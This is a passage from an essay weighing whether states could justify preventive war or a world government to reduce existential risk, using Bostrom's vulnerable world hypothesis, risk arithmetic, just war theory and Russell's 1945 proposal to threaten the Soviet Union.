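The argument for accepting the danger is much weaker if the yearly risk is falling. If the risk starts at 0.5 percent and shrinks by 3 percent of its value each year, as rivals learn to manage crises, the total would never exceed about 15 percent, however long the world stayed divided. A transition with a 20 percent risk would then always be more dangerous than staying divided. A "black ball", meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, would strengthen the argument because it would suddenly raise the yearly risk.

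Estimates differ widely even for nuclear war. Bostrom cites a 2013 study that put the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union above 50 percent. He also cites Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the probability has always been very low. An even chance of war over the roughly 45 years of the Cold War is equivalent to a risk of about 1.5 percent a year. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not settle the dispute. The chance of getting through those 81 years without one would be 67 percent at a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, and 92 percent at a yearly risk of 0.1 percent.

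Uncertainty about the yearly risk of catastrophe can also favour making the attempt. A person who thought yearly risks of 0.1 and 0.5 percent equally likely would put the chance of catastrophe within a century at about 24 percent, slightly higher than the danger of the attempt.

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom suggests, and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an online critique, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom answers that even one such person may be too many if that person could kill billions. He suggests that halving the number of such people might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. The critique also questions whether technological development has to continue. Bostrom thinks stopping it everywhere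 would be unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself, but he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

### Whether a singleton would remove the risk

A singleton might end wars between states but still face accidents, terrorism and rebellion. If a yearly risk of 0.1 percent remained, the risk in a divided world would have to be about 0.32 percent a year to justify a 20 percent danger in the transition, instead of the 0.22 percent that would be enough if no risk remained.

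Reducing the remaining risk could require extreme control. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI looks for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. He does not recommend building it now, but it illustrates a difficulty for the whole argument, since the powers that would make a singleton most effective against catastrophe would also make it most dangerous if the wrong people controlled it.

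Repression might even create new enemies of civilization. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, names this possibility after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is not evidence of how common such people are, but anyone relying on a harsh singleton for safety should allow for them. Ćirković would rather oppose totalitarianism and map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can find the dangerous ones before anybody builds them. He presents both ideas as additions to Bostrom's proposals. The map would be very hard to draw, though, and could help malicious people find dangerous technologies.

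### Whether the attempt would succeed, and whether it could wait

An attempt could also fail without causing a catastrophe, leaving the world as divided as before. If it had a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, a 40 percent chance of success and a 40 percent chance of achieving nothing, the yearly risk of catastrophe in a divided world would have to be about 0.40 percent to justify the attempt over a century. This estimate is optimistic, because states that had just defeated a bid for supremacy would probably trust each other less than before.

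Several governments might also find the argument convincing. Two independent attempts, each with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, would have a 36 percent chance of causing at least one. Bostrom and his colleagues describe a related problem called the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a step alone, someone will probably take it even if it is unwise and they all mean well. If five governments could each try to form a singleton, and each independently had a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, the chance that at least one would make this mistake would be about 41 percent.

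Waiting can be better than either acting now or never acting. At a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, a ten-year delay carries about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. If states used those years to reduce the danger of the transition from 20 to 10 percent, the total risk would be about 14 percent. States might also use the time to make the divided world safer. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, proposes that states and global institutions share the work of protecting humanity through mutual restraint and resilience. Lewis-Jones, in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, suggests an arrangement for "common security" among the great powers. If such measures cut the yearly risk from 0.5 to 0.2 percent, the total over a century would be about 18 percent, less than the 20 percent danger of attempting the transition now.

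Bostrom is sceptical about waiting because international agreements can take decades, while in a bad case a dangerous technology might come with only hours or days of warning. During the Cold War, everyone accepted that nuclear war was possible, yet the superpowers achieved only limited disarmament. He is right that protection may take longer to build than the warning allows. This is a good reason to start building institutions early, but a poor one for starting a war, which could destroy the trust those institutions need. A leader whose advantage is about to run out may still prefer to fight at once, for the same reason that a declining state may.

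### Adding the chance of permanent tyranny

These calculations treat every successful singleton as a good result. Bostrom warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure", which a harmful ideology or special interest group might capture permanently.

The next table again assumes that the attempt has a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and otherwise produces a singleton. It also assumes that permanent tyranny would be exactly as bad as the catastrophe the singleton was meant to prevent.

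| Chance that the singleton is a permanent tyranny | Total danger of the attempt | Yearly risk that would justify it over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.22% |
| 10% | 28% | 0.33% |
| 25% | 40% | 0.51% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.91% |

With a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, a one in four chance of tyranny makes the attempt slightly worse than staying divided. This comparison may still understate the danger of the attempt, because humanity might recover from a war that killed 15 percent of its people but by definition could not escape a permanent tyranny. If the tyranny were three times as bad as the war, even a 10 percent chance of it would make the attempt as bad as a 44 percent chance of such a war.

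Supporters can always strengthen their case by considering a longer future. Over a thousand years, a yearly risk of 0.1 percent becomes a cumulative risk of about 63 percent. But a tyranny could last just as long, and its harm would also grow with time.

Their better reply is that a divided world could also end in tyranny. Bostrom argues that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis, and the same could be true of singletons. If a singleton is coming anyway, as he thinks more likely than not, the choice is between better and worse ways of forming it. But almost anyone who wanted to rule the world would claim to offer the better way. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that measures to protect humanity could serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They also object to treating a risk as if it were a threat.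 A threat is direct and close, while a risk is only a condition that makes harm possible, so a government that used emergency powers against every risk would always have a reason to use them.

### Why most just war theorists reject preventive war

Even a favourable calculation would leave out who is put in danger and whether they agreed to it. A state that went to war to form a singleton would kill people in other countries, many of whom had threatened nobody, for the sake of everyone's future safety.

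Just war theory is the main tradition of moral thought about when states may fight and how. Most of its modern followers reject preventive war. During the dispute over Iraq, the Eastern Division of the American Philosophical Association voted 1,202 to 263 for a statement that just war theory and international law allow war only in self-defence.

Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a state may strike first if an enemy plainly intends to harm it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. He accepts Israel's attack in 1967 on these grounds, but rejects wars fought only to preserve a balance of power. He thinks soldiers lose their right not to be attacked "because they pose a danger to other people" (quoted in *The Traditional Theory of the Just War*). This reasoning may not apply to the engineers at a rival's data centre, who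 are not soldiers and whose work might never endanger anyone.

David Luban rejects Walzer's appeal to rights and defends the ban on preventive war by its consequences. He argues that if every state could attack to forestall a distant threat, wars would become too frequent and routine. In a 2004 article, available in Russian as Luban (2016), he allows a narrow exception for serious threats from rogue states. The exception does not cover threats to a country's prosperity, or threats that are serious for reasons other than the target's deliberate acts. A state could not use it to attack a rival that was merely outgrowing everyone else, but might be able to use it against an aggressive government that was building AI weapons to disarm its neighbours.

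An exception for attacking rogue states is hard to keep narrow, because the attacker usually decides which states count as rogues. Shue (2005) thinks Luban's article largely defends President George W. Bush's policy of attacking before threats become imminent, even though Luban rejects a general right to do so.

In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan first makes preventive war look easier to justify. He argues that all defence is preventive, because nobody can defend against harm that has already happened. An attack in progress matters partly because it is good evidence of harm to come. He imagines a patient who will soon be temporarily paralysed and discovers that an old enemy plans to kill him in hospital. The enemy has written the plan in a diary, but the police do not believe the patient, and he has nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks killing the enemy first would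 be justified.

A state facing permanent subordination resembles the patient in some ways. It expects to become helpless and has no world police to call. But it seldom has anything like the diary. It usually knows that its rival is growing stronger and only suspects what the rival will do with that strength. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, also argues that rare preventive wars could be moral, depending on what the attacker knows. Governments know little about each other's AI projects, so few could meet a demanding standard of knowledge.

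McMahan then raises an objection that better evidence would not resolve. However useful a war is, it wrongs the people attacked unless they have done something that makes them liable to attack. He compares this with punishment, where it would be unjust to imprison people who had committed no crime even if the only purpose of prison were to prevent future crimes. McMahan (2007), in *Tanner Lecture Commentary*, applies the same principle to countries. A country can become liable before it attacks anyone, because preparing an attack can itself be a wrong, much as conspiracy is a crime, but it does not become liable merely by becoming powerful. McMahan concludes that preventive war can be just in principle, but only very rarely in practice.

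This objection is even more serious for a leader that wants to conquer the world to make it safe. A declining state can at least point to a rival that may harm it. The leader would attack other states because a divided world is dangerous, and they are no more to blame for that than the leader is.

Some people would answer that no moral rule is worth the destruction of civilization. Walzer himself allows an exception for a "supreme emergency", such as Britain's danger from Nazi Germany in 1940, when he thinks even the deliberate bombing of civilians could be excusable. He requires the danger to be extreme and imminent. A yearly risk of 0.5 percent could add up to an extreme danger over time, but in any particular year there is a 99.5 percent chance that the catastrophe will not happen and people will have more time to find another solution.

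### Russell's threat, judged by both standards

While only the United States had atomic bombs, Bertrand Russell wanted the West to make the Soviet Union accept international control, by threatening war if necessary. The EA Forum entry on the vulnerable world hypothesis describes his 1945 speech to the House of Lords about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as arguably an early version of the hypothesis. His proposal is a real example of accepting a danger now to avoid a greater one later.

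His ultimatum could have reduced the expected number of deaths. Suppose that it had an even chance of causing a war that killed 20 million people, and that a divided world had a one in ten chance of a later war that killed 400 million. The expected deaths are 10 million from the ultimatum and 40 million from leaving the world divided. The ultimatum would then save lives on average if it had more than a 25 percent chance of removing the later danger.

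A failed ultimatum to Stalin would probably have increased the danger of a later war. If it doubled the chance of that war, the threat would have needed a 62.5 percent chance of success to be worth making. If the chance that Stalin gave way was only even, the West would have needed at least a one in four chance of winning the resulting war so completely that it could impose control. The American officers who studied the planned atomic offensive in 1949 did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender. Stalin could also have agreed and then continued atomic work in secret, since Western governments did not know where his main atomic plants were.

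Russell also underestimated what waiting could achieve. By the mid-1960s each superpower had nuclear forces that were reasonably likely to survive a first strike and retaliate, which made a surprise attack much less attractive, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without a great war. He could not have known this, and the world's survival does not prove that the odds were good. If the chance of a nuclear war was above one half, his fear was reasonable and the world was lucky. Even then, he had little evidence that the threat his plan depended on would work.

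The proposal is harder to defend under just war theory. The Soviet Union had committed serious wrongs, including annexing the Baltic states and imposing communist governments in eastern Europe. Those wrongs might have made its leaders liable to some use of force, but they did not make the inhabitants of Moscow or Leningrad liable to atomic bombing. Refusing to join an international authority was not an act of aggression either.

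McMahan asks whether a state that claims a right to preventive war would grant the same right to its enemies. Russell's policy does badly on this test, because the Soviet Union could have used the same reasoning to claim a right to attack the United States first.

Russell's defenders can say that he hoped the threat would make war unnecessary, and that nobody dies if a threat succeeds. But a government that means to carry out its threat must also be able to justify the war. The West could have bluffed, but if Stalin had refused, it would have had to back down or start the war after all. A threat to cut off trade or aid would have been much easier to justify, but Stalin would have had less reason to give in to it.
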